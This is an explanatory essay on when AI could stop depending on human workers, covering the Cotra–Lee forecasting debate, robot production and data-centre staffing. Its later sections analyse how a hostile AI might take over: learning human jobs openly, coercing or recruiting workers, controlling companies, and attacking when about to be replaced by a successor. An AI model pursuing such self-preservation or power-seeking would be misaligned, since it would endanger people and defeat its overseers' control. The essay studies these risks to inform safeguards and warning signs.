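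Self-sufficiency requires more than adequacy, because output also has to exceed what wears out. Suppose AI chips last five years, so a fifth of them need replacing each year. Suppose also that factories currently make half as many chips a year as are already in use. If everyone died, output could fall by 60% before the number of working chips began to shrink. Machines that could maintain only a tenth of today's output would be adequate, but the number of working chips would shrink.

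### Cotra's dates for six milestones

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories and their suppliers to power plants. Her median dates for parity appear in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay on AI software engineering. Her dates for research adequacy and supremacy come from her newsletter. For production adequacy and supremacy, the table gives only the limits implied by the order of the thresholds.

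| Milestone | What would be true | Cotra's date |
|---|---|---|
| Research adequacy | AI could make some progress in AI research alone | By about 2028, possibly already |
| Research parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the researchers | Early 2030 |
| Research supremacy | Researchers would slow the work down | Within a year of research parity |
| Production adequacy | Machines could make some chips and power alone | Mid-2032 or earlier |
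| Production parity | Losing the machines would cut output more than losing the people | Mid-2032 |
| Production supremacy | People would only get in the way | Mid-2032 or later |

The essay's median forecasts are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a production milestone that also includes fighting a war. It measures parity against going back to the AI of 2020, and says its forecasts could easily shift.

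Cotra expects parity in production to come little more than two years after parity in research. She told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outperform the best experts at all remote work by the early 2030s. Such AI could first use human labour to build robots for itself. Within a year or two, she thinks, those robots might be running and repairing the chip factories and gathering the raw materials. Most of the disagreement about her forecast concerns those last few years.

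### Ten years or fifty?

In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They use the same definition of self-sufficient AI but disagree widely about when it will arrive. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He also sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives, which leaves a 30 to 40% chance that it arrives more than 50 years from now.

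In the debate, Cotra also calls her self-sufficiency forecast a "10-year 50% forecast", which would mean an even chance by about 2036, roughly four years after her date for production parity. The two dates are compatible because machines could matter more than people and still need them.

Lee bases his forecast on years of reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunch around a university campus and wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he doesn't think they needed a major hardware breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis now work, but he expects them to take years to replace most taxi drivers. Once someone builds a humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there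 are 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

Two slow products are weak evidence about robots in general, but economic history gives Lee's caution some further support. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change point to more than a century of roughly 2% annual economic growth, which neither electricity nor computers sped up. People who expect fast change point to a longer record, in which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. We can't tell from either record what will happen when machines can make more machines, so the specific obstacles matter more.

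### Brains or bodies?

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but they can't do much useful work. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling the robots isn't good enough, as was the case with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quickly.

Lee thinks robots' bodies fall short too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance, which is hard for people, but struggle to pick up an object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so AI has no such data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

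There is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot when a human brain makes up for their limits. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid hooks that have no sense of touch. People have also handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them.

Teleoperation could help show, one task at a time, whether a robot is limited by its body or its AI. If a remote operator can do the job through the robot, the body is good enough and only the AI is missing, but if the operator fails too, the body is inadequate. Meta's trial robots can't yet handle its densest cabling, and a useful test would be whether a skilled remote operator could do it with the same arms.

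Owners could also adapt their equipment to suit robots. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most work if engineers redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs. But owners would first have to replace a great deal of equipment.

### Robots that wear out

Lee also worries about the durability of robot bodies. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. These figures are illustrative. He argues that a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would not be economically viable.

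Whether replacing people with robots would be viable depends on the cost of repairs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. On the same assumptions, a robot that broke down every week would do about $5,000 worth of work between repairs. If it worked at a third of a person's speed, that would fall to $1,680, and a trip back to the factory could easily cost more.

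Prices are already near that level. Binder reports that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. But a low price doesn't help much if the robot can't do the work or soon breaks.

In a self-sufficient industry, robots would have to repair each other. If each robot worked 140 hours between breakdowns and each repair took 14 hours of robot labour, the fleet would spend 10% of its working time on repairs. If each repair took 140 hours, repairs would take up all of the fleet's working time.

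Cotra asked Lee whether, once robots had good enough bodies, he would trust a trend in robot production the way people trust the trend in solar panels. Lee agreed that output and manufacturing costs would then be fairly predictable, but said repairability would not be. He compared it to Waymo's software, which handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago. Getting to 99.99% meant making a hundredth as many mistakes, and nobody could predict how long that would take.

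### The last 1% of the work

Simple robots can often do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person does the rest. A robot arm bolted to the floor might assemble a product while a worker brings it boxes of parts. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and then expand the operation. This could continue for a long time, because each worker would become more productive.

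Binder accepts that a few tasks may resist automation but doesn't think they would hold back growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that production could continue without people. If making a chip takes 1,000 different tasks and robots can do 990 of them, production will still stop when nobody is left to do the other ten.

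Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the remaining tasks. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from one broad body of training data. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. However, robots have far fewer recordings of people doing physical work to learn from than language models had text, and a robot's failed attempt can break something.

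The leftover work is also widely scattered. Lee mentions mines, logging, telephone poles and the crawl spaces where someone has to connect fibre cables. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. If each round-the-clock post takes five people, 100,000 mines, factories, ports and power plants with one post each would need 500,000 people, and a thousand people could cover only 200 of those sites.

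### What chip workers know

Tacit knowledge is workers' practical skill that isn't written in manuals. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

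Cotra replies that AI could learn these skills while the workers are still there. Automating their jobs would be profitable, so companies would train AI on this knowledge. AI may also become much better at learning unfamiliar work from textbooks and trial and error. It could then do a new task badly at first and improve, without stopping production.

Lee's example is most convincing if people disappear before AI has learned their jobs. By the time AI is nearly self-sufficient, it would have been doing most of the work for some time. The danger would be rare faults that only a few people had ever fixed.

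Trial and error is also slow in a chip factory. A wafer for an advanced chip typically takes around three months to go through production, so engineers may wait that long to find out whether an early change worked. Clever AI could learn more from each batch, and measurements during production would help. But a problem that needed ten full rounds in sequence would still take about two and a half years.

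### Would it pay to remove the last worker?

Collier suggested that automating the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure. It would save thousands of salaries, but he doubted it would speed up production much. He suspected that most routine tasks were already automated, and that the hard part of building factories elsewhere was passing on the Taiwanese workers' expertise.

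Cotra focuses more on building new factories than on speeding up old ones. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to expand. Robots that could do the work would remove that limit. Lee agrees that being able to build more chip factories would be profitable.

This is a strong incentive to automate most of the work, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose a chip factory costs $20 billion, lasts ten years and employs 3,000 people at $100,000 each. The factory costs $2 billion a year and the workers $300 million. Removing the last 1% of the workers would save $3 million a year, which is hardly worth the risk of a stoppage. Data centres are similar, since technicians' pay is tiny compared with the cost of the hardware. Full automation would therefore probably come only as a by-product of robots that owners bought for other reasons.

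In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. AI companies are keen to automate, and they could take over suppliers that were slow to do so. Such takeovers seem plausible for chip design and data centres, but less so for every quartz mine, chemical plant and shipping line that the suppliers use.

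### Routes without humanoid robots

Self-sufficient machines needn't look like people. Binder expects robotic arms, self-driving excavators and tools mounted directly on machines to do most industrial work. Cotra also considers a stranger possibility, in which highly intelligent AI directs people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Something that small can copy itself within hours, as bacteria do, but that doesn't prove anyone could design a version that makes chips or power plants.

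Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A machine with skin that heals might likewise need technology very different from today's motors and steel. He and Cotra disagree about how long it would take an AI far more intelligent than any person to invent that technology. Cotra doesn't want to give this route a very low probability, partly because there is little evidence on either side.

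### How many people does AI need now?

Cotra also suggested a weaker milestone, in which AI no longer needs skilled people but still needs people to do physical work. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them what to do. She asked whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, probably tens of millions. He thinks a society run this way could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, though he hopes people would refuse to live like that.

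Cotra said she was imagining millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee still disagreed, mainly because the remaining work is spread around the world. Earpieces would reduce the need for training, but workers would still have to travel to sites such as the mine.

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee seems to agree. Very few of them work at data centres. At the earlier ratio of 0.25 to 1 worker per megawatt, 100 gigawatts of AI data centres would employ 25,000 to 100,000 people, at most 1% of ten million. Replacing every guard, technician and facilities engineer with a robot would therefore barely reduce the number of people AI needs.

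The total also depends on how one counts workers. Suppose a copper mine employs 1,000 people and sells 2% of its copper to the AI industry. The industry depends on 20 workers if they are counted in proportion to the copper it buys, but on all 1,000 if the mine can't operate without its full staff. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the total changes.

### From 16,000 robots to 100 million

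*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months since 2022. At that rate it would reach 64,000 in 2026, 256,000 in 2027 and just over a million in 2028. The table shows when the total built since the start of 2025 would pass one million and 100 million at three growth rates.

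| Output doubles every | Where that rate comes from | One million built | 100 million built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022 to 2025 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022 to 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 3 years | Average for five kinds of robot | 2037 | 2057 |

The calculation assumes that growth never slows, that buyers want all the robots and that none wears out. Wear would matter little if growth were fast, because nearly all the robots would be new. If the robots lasted only three years and output doubled every three years, the fleet in use would reach 100 million about three years later than the table shows.

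The six-month rate probably won't last. Denain and Rivière consider it anomalous because it started from a tiny base and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They are more confident in the ten-month rate for four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security work.

Parts will also limit growth. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought all of the world's current supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and often more than two years in the West.

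Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create huge demand. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The six-month trend gives over 16 million for 2030, which is above the 15 million mark. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, because the estimates assume that people still build the robots.

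### If robots could build everything

Production could grow much faster once robots made other robots. Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that machinery and AI replace every worker and that production methods stay the same. He calculates that the economy would then double roughly every year if it put all its output back into expansion, or every 20 months if half of the output went to people's needs.

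The change would take time because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the transition and finds that electricity output would take about four to five years to double under the most plausible assumptions. The number of robots would pass 20 million after about four years if all equipment ran around the clock. At that pace, going from a capable robot to 100 million of them would take less than the 10 to 20 years Lee expects.

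But the model's timeline starts only when machines can do every job, and it assumes they can do so at a known and modest cost. Lee doubts that assumption. The calculation wouldn't apply if robots broke down every week or couldn't do the last 1% of the work. Binder says that current AI isn't close to replacing people in every kind of cognitive work, and that nobody knows whether AI that can will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His results are therefore stronger evidence about how fast machines could spread than about when they will be ready.

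Some researchers expect even faster growth. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. In the three stages they describe, AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the same subject, estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the number doubled yearly at first, it would be doubling weekly after about two to ten years.

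A reader of the essay objected that energy would limit growth if the factories ran on solar power. A simple calculation supports this. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy needed to make it, an economy that used all its energy to make panels would still need about eight months to double. Doubling every week would require panels that generated that energy in ten days, and a real economy would also need energy to make everything else.

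### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether advances in specialised machines are a sign that self-sufficiency is getting closer. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain, including specialised machines in TSMC's factories or at power plants. If that automation didn't advance, she would expect self-sufficiency to come later. Lee expects specialised machines to advance anyway while people keep doing the last part of each job. If robots improved rapidly but companies made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

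Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch in humanoid robots over the next two or three years, and both want to see how much more capable the robots become. Cotra would like a graph of progress in robotic hands, and would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee puts particular weight on cost and ease of repair. Buyers could measure these together as the price of an hour's useful work, including repairs.

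Both would also track how many humanoid robots manufacturers make. Output in 2028 would be about 32,000 if it doubled every three years, 194,000 if it doubled every ten months and just over a million if it doubled every six months. Lee says a rapid rise would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

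## Does AI's dependence on people protect them?

If everyone died, today's AI would soon stop working. Some writers conclude that even a hostile AI would have to keep people alive until machines could replace them. A similar argument applies to human rulers and company owners, who can't entirely ignore the people whose work they need. Both arguments are partly right, but this dependence protects fewer people than it first seems to, and the protection weakens as machines improve.

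### Why killing everyone could be self-defeating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied on its blog that both sides can lose a conflict. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

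1. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them.
2. To survive, it needs working chips and electricity.
3. People maintain the chips and the electricity supply, and nothing can yet replace them.
4. An AI that killed everyone before replacing them would therefore probably destroy itself and fail to achieve its goals.

AI Impacts puts a GPU's working life at five to seven years. Making new ones takes tacit knowledge and a global supply chain with only a few key companies at each step.

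The first premise doesn't hold for every AI. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might have no long-term goals, but such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. A more worrying exception is an AI that, like some human murderers, doesn't mind destroying itself. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a related post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such an AI might need to hack only one nuclear weapon and let people do the rest. Some people would probably survive, though, and the AI wouldn't be around to kill them.

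### Could an AI prepare first?

AI Impacts argues that even if a very capable AI worked out how to run the whole supply chain by itself, it couldn't be sure of succeeding without trying. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because most people have good hands and still find a new trade hard to learn. If survival required 500 separate skills and the AI had a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, it would still have about a 40% chance of failing at one or more.

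An AI that depends on people could practise doing their work. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making chips or running a power grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. That is a good reply if the AI has to practise in secret, but companies want to automate chip factories and power plants anyway, so an AI could learn the work openly, at its owners' expense. One reader of the LessWrong post made the same point, that people would help to build AI that runs on its own. Inspectors watching the robots could not see whether the AI had its own reasons for learning the work.

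An AI might also persuade or force skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts considers this much harder than winning over a small group, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, in many countries. However, most of them wouldn't have to know what they were helping with. A copper miner, for example, can work without knowing who buys the copper. An AI that gained control of the right companies, openly or through managers who followed its advice, would take over their workforce and could keep paying wages.

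### How long would it have to wait?

A commenter on the AI Impacts post agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people at first, but says the interesting question is for how long. The commenter complains that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side, so it misses obvious partial solutions and overstates the difficulties.

The AI wouldn't need a working chip factory on its first day without people, only enough confidence that it could build one before its existing chips ran out. It could also make do with fewer chips. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a tenth of them would still work after about 26 years, although ageing would probably shorten that. Nobody else would be using electricity or fuel, so the AI could take over whatever people had left behind, and it might need only one working site to rebuild from.

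The weak point in this plan is the robots, which would have to keep the power and cooling running from the start while also repairing each other. Today's robots can't do either. Spare chips would be of little use if the last working robot arm broke in the first month. The commenter is right that an AI could attack long before it had replaced the whole supply chain, but it would first need a sizeable group of capable robots.

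Whether an AI would take the risk also depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it gave itself a 30% chance of rebuilding after killing everyone and a 90% chance of surviving if it waited. It would do better to wait. But if its developer was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, waiting might offer only a 10% chance. Attacking would then look better, and the AI's dependence on people would not deter it.

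Other AI systems might also protect people. *One does not simply replace the humans* points out that an AI would find it much harder to kill everyone if equally intelligent AIs stood to lose from it. An AI that still needed people would have a selfish reason to defend them. That protection would fail if the AIs cooperated with each other, or once they all had robots.

### Taking control without killing anyone

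The AI Impacts argument is about extinction, but an AI could take power and leave people alive. Cotra says in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks. The systems would need to be self-sufficient only before killing the last person. Manipulated or coerced people could help them become self-sufficient, perhaps in secret.

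An AI that depends on workers has a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to treat them well. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them cruelly. Dependence also would not protect everyone. If AI needed 50 million workers, it would have a reason to keep alive those workers and the people who fed and cared for them, but most of the world's eight billion people could still be unprotected.

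The number of people needed also affects how easily an AI could find them. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She argues that once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious concern.

If AI needed ten million human helpers, one person in 800 would have to agree or submit. If it needed only a thousand, the share would fall to one in eight million, though Lee objects that those people would also have to be in the right places.

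Companies and governments might build the robots that would make AI less dependent on people. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines car factories switching to making robots, much as they switched to military goods in wartime, perhaps with AI coaching unskilled workers by phone at first. He thinks whoever first built an economy run on robots would gain a huge economic and military advantage.

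Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect people to be useful to AI only for a while. According to The Spectator, they accept in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, and might have to manipulate them. The magazine describes a 2002 experiment in which a person playing an AI had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. At least two gatekeepers agreed, although the player had nothing of value to offer. This was a game with no real danger, so it is weak evidence of how a guard or an engineer would behave.

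The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, explains why the need for people wouldn't last. People are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Once it had a more efficient replacement, it would have no reason to keep them.

Efficiency may be a weak motive for replacing the last few workers, since their wages are tiny compared with the cost of a chip factory. But an AI trying to keep power might pay far more to replace them than a factory owner would, because people who can switch it off or build a rival are a danger to it.

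### Soldiers who can refuse

Dependence on people also limits what human leaders can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on others, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. Advanced AI could do this work instead and obey a single leader. According to the paper, the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and it could happen even in an established democracy.

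*Liberty by Design* makes the same argument about institutions in general. A company, government or army fails today if its people walk out, but once machines do the work, its leaders may be the only people with power over it. The essay also claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders.

The historical evidence for that claim is mixed. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused coup leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but other commanders obeyed and their soldiers killed many civilians. Refusal works when a leader can't find enough people who will obey, and automation reduces the number needed.

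A coup that relies on AI instead of soldiers and officials could also put its leader at risk, because people who can refuse a dictator can also help restrain an AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily use people to control it, so an AI with its own goals could very easily take power instead.

People could lose influence slowly, without a coup, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises the process, AI becomes more capable than human experts in one area after another, people lose influence over important institutions, and those institutions slowly stop serving them. The change is effectively irreversible. Nobody has to order it, because each employer or ministry may have a sensible reason to replace its staff.

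*The Intelligence Curse* focuses on whether governments and companies depend on people for money. A government that gets its money from oil can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing their work, and governments and companies that get their money from AI might do the same. Norway grew rich on oil and still looks after its citizens, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Its example suggests that people should secure their political rights before their work loses its value.

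### What an idle gigawatt costs

Data-centre staff might seem well placed to act as this kind of check, because a few hundred people look after equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, and stopping it would be very expensive.

Forethought estimates that a gigawatt site costs $37.6 billion over five years, which works out at about $860,000 an hour, or $20.6 million a day. While the site was idle, the owner would save only about $60,000 an hour on electricity, at $60 per megawatt-hour. Lost revenue could be higher than the cost, at $1.8 million an hour if customers paid $3 an hour for each of the site's 600,000 GPUs.

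Even a staff of 1,000, at $150,000 each, costs only $150 million a year. A complete stoppage would cost the owner that much in just over a week. If the staff could stop the site, the owner would do better to double their pay than endure a long strike.

But a walkout wouldn't stop the site straight away. If the technicians left for 30 days and each failed GPU took its eight-GPU server out of service, about 6% of the servers would be idle by the end. An average of about 3% would be idle over the month, a loss worth $18 million. The strike could cost the owner less than one day of complete shutdown would.

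Facilities engineers have more leverage. Suppose each building has one serious power or cooling fault a month on average, and enough spare equipment to survive the first but not the second. If nobody made repairs, a building would have an 8% chance of stopping within two weeks, 26% within a month and 59% within two months. On an eight-building campus, about two buildings would have stopped after a month.

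| Who stops work | What the owner would notice | Who could stand in |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | About 6% of servers idle after a month | Manufacturers' staff, technicians from other sites |
| Facilities engineers | About a quarter of buildings stopped after a month | Managers, equipment suppliers |
| Guards | Weaker protection at once, but no loss of computing | Other guard companies |
| Crew of an on-site gas plant | Turbines stopping over days to weeks | Turbine makers' service staff |
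| Chip-factory workers | No replacement chips after some months | Very few people |

These estimates assume the owner finds no replacements. But 20 people working 12-hour shifts without days off could fill ten positions around the clock for a few weeks. A large company could bring them from its other sites, though they wouldn't know the building as well. It could also move some computing elsewhere.

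### What strike law allows

American law protects most private employees who strike, though not managers, but employers may permanently replace those who strike over pay. Guards can strike, but the federal labour board won't certify a union to represent them if it also admits other workers, which makes it harder for all the workers at a site to act together.

Engineers also have to be careful about when they leave. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let a concrete company sue a union whose drivers had walked out, leaving wet concrete in their trucks, because the union had not taken reasonable precautions against the damage. Engineers who walked out during a cooling failure could face a similar claim. An orderly departure would be safer for them but would give the owner time to bring in replacements.

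About half the permanent workers at a typical data centre are employed by contractors. Any dispute they have is normally with the contractor, and the data-centre owner can hire another firm. The owner can also set aside a separate gate for the contractor's workers, which limits where they may picket.

The law mainly protects strikes over pay and working conditions, so a strike to stop an owner misusing AI would have less protection, and perhaps none. In Britain, a union must normally hold a ballot and give at least ten days' notice before a strike, and a purely political strike has no legal protection. Someone trying to stop a coup might reasonably ignore these rules, but would need colleagues willing to do the same.

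The 1981 strike by American air traffic controllers shows that a small group of skilled workers can lose their jobs even when they are expensive to replace. Nearly 13,000 controllers walked out, although federal employees had no right to strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the government was prepared to pay to replace them. Meanwhile, supervisors, controllers who had stayed at work and military staff kept much of the traffic moving.

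### Would they know what to refuse?

A soldier ordered to shoot at a crowd knows what the order means, but a technician replacing a transceiver can't tell whether the servers are processing a student's homework question or plans for a coup. Data-centre workers could therefore refuse to take part in something like a coup only if someone with access to the software told them about it.

Office staff are more likely to know how their employer's technology is used. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Staff pressure can work, but its success depends on how much the employer needs the protesters.

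Suppose a site has 100 trained workers and could keep going for a while with 20. More than 80 would have to refuse to work before the site stopped. If robots cut the number needed to five, more than 95 would have to refuse. The owner would also find it much easier to choose five loyal people than 20. Strict vetting can keep out spies, but it also lets an owner select people who won't question orders.

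### Who gains from the dependence?

AI's dependence on people gives them some time, as long as the AI aims to survive and can wait until it no longer needs them. How much time depends mostly on how soon robots can do the physical work, and Cotra's and Lee's forecasts for that are decades apart. The delay makes AI safer only if developers and governments use it. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

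AI's dependence on people could also give governments and AI companies warning of a takeover attempt. Cotra suggests asking how an AI that tried to take over in the near future would make itself less dependent on people, and then watching for those steps. An unexplained purchase of robots, or an AI gaining control of power equipment without the owner's approval, would be stronger evidence of an attempt than a general rise in automation. But the number of people AI needs could fall quickly near the end, because one good general-purpose robot might replace people in many of the remaining jobs at once.

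Workers have bargaining power mainly over their own pay and conditions. At a data centre, facilities engineers and power-plant crews probably have the most, and they will lose some of it as sites need fewer of them. The general public has much less bargaining power because most people do no work that AI depends on, so they would have to rely on laws and elections.

*The Intelligence Curse* proposes developing technologies that keep people relevant. A government could also require data centres to keep human staff. This would be cheap, but if machines could run the site alone, the staff couldn't stop it by refusing to work. They would need the authority to shut it down and a working manual switch.

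## Which jobs are likely to last, and how many people could they employ?

Data-centre jobs won't all disappear at once. Better robots could take over much of a technician's work, but the law would still limit who may arrest an intruder, and a foreign government that doesn't trust the owner's cameras might still want people on site. The number of jobs also depends on how much capacity companies build, so growth could hide the effect of automation for years.

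### Nine jobs compared

The table splits the facilities engineers into electricians and cooling mechanics, because different obstacles protect their work.

| Job | What machines already do | What holds back the rest | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol guard | Watch fences, check alarms, walk set routes | Cost of remote supervision | One operator watching many patrols |
| Responding guard | Follow an intruder on camera | Law on arrest and force | Barriers that hold until the police arrive |
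| Control-room operator | Adjust cooling, sort alarms, switch to backup power | Trust, and rare failures | A long safety record, with experts on call |
| Technician | Find faulty servers, restart them, carry racks | Dexterity among dense cables | Racks built for robots, or leaving faults unrepaired |
| Electrician | Monitor equipment, isolate faults | Dangerous and varied work, licensing | Equipment that robots can swap safely, and new rules |
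| Cooling mechanic | Control fans and valves, detect leaks | Dexterity, and rare faults in awkward places | Standard units that robots can replace whole |
| Power-plant operator | Balance supply, start and stop turbines | Nuclear law, and breakdowns | Rules that allow remote control, more reliable plant |
| Inspector | Watch gates, count chips | Distrust between owner and inspector | Monitoring equipment that both sides trust |
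| Site manager | Draft procedures, arrange shifts | Someone must answer for the site | Contracts and laws that accept a remote manager |

Patrol guards' jobs look the least secure, because a robot can patrol a fence without legal powers or dexterity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers* also says that cameras with AI may limit employment for some guards.

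Technicians could lose their jobs more suddenly. Once a robot can handle dense cabling reliably, its maker could copy the software to every other robot of the same type. Owners could also choose racks that are easier for robots to work on when they next replace their equipment.

Electricians and cooling mechanics should keep their jobs longer. Switchgear and pipework typically stay in a building for 20 years or more, so owners have fewer chances to redesign them. The work is also hard to standardise. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes cooling workers who weld pipes, handle refrigerants and connect coolant to individual server parts. Electricians need a licence to work on live circuits, because a mistake can wreck millions of dollars' worth of computers.

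A law that requires human workers can change faster than engineers can build machines to replace them. Under the proposed US rules for microreactors, a fleet of fifty might need five licensed operators instead of about 1,000, even if the machines didn't improve. A guard who responds to intrusions could lose the job even if the law stayed the same, because the owner could build a thicker wall.

The jobs of control-room operator and site manager could last, but most of the posts could disappear because one person can work for several sites from a single office.

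### Rare work lasts, but employs few people

Suppose an electrical fault occurs once a year at each site and takes 16 hours to fix. A robot kept on site only for that job would be idle more than 99.8% of the time, so no owner would buy one. A person who travelled between sites, spending nine hours travelling for each visit, could cover about 70 sites. People would therefore keep the job, but 100 sites would employ only one or two of them.

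An inspector who spends 20 minutes on each of 300 racks needs 100 hours. Four such visits a year to each of 100 campuses would take 40,000 hours, enough work for about 23 full-time inspectors, not counting travel. If a treaty required an inspector at every campus at all hours, the total would be about 500.

General-purpose robots could make it worthwhile to automate rare tasks. A robot already used every day to replace parts could also fix a fault that occurs once a year, at almost no extra cost. But it would need to be good at unfamiliar work, and today's robots are not.

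### Capacity times staffing

The number of permanent on-site jobs follows from two figures:

jobs = capacity in megawatts × workers per megawatt

If data centre capacity quadruples while the number of workers per megawatt halves, the number of jobs doubles. For example, 25 gigawatts of capacity would need 25,000 workers at one per megawatt, and 100 gigawatts would need 50,000 at one for every two megawatts.

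Rising employment during a boom is therefore poor evidence that people are hard to replace, because fast growth can offset many of the jobs lost to automation. If capacity grew 25% a year, owners could cut the number of workers per gigawatt by 20% a year without reducing total employment. But if building then stopped at 100 gigawatts and the number of workers per gigawatt halved again, the 50,000 jobs would fall back to 25,000.

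At between 0.4 workers per megawatt, the figure for Google's Kansas City campus, and one, the figure for Stargate's in Wisconsin, 100 gigawatts of AI data centres would employ 40,000 to 100,000 people. Official figures put that range in proportion:

| US comparison | Number | 40,000 to 100,000 jobs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian labour force, October 2026 | 170.7 million | 0.02% to 0.06% |
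| Security guards, 2024 | 1.26 million | 3% to 8% |

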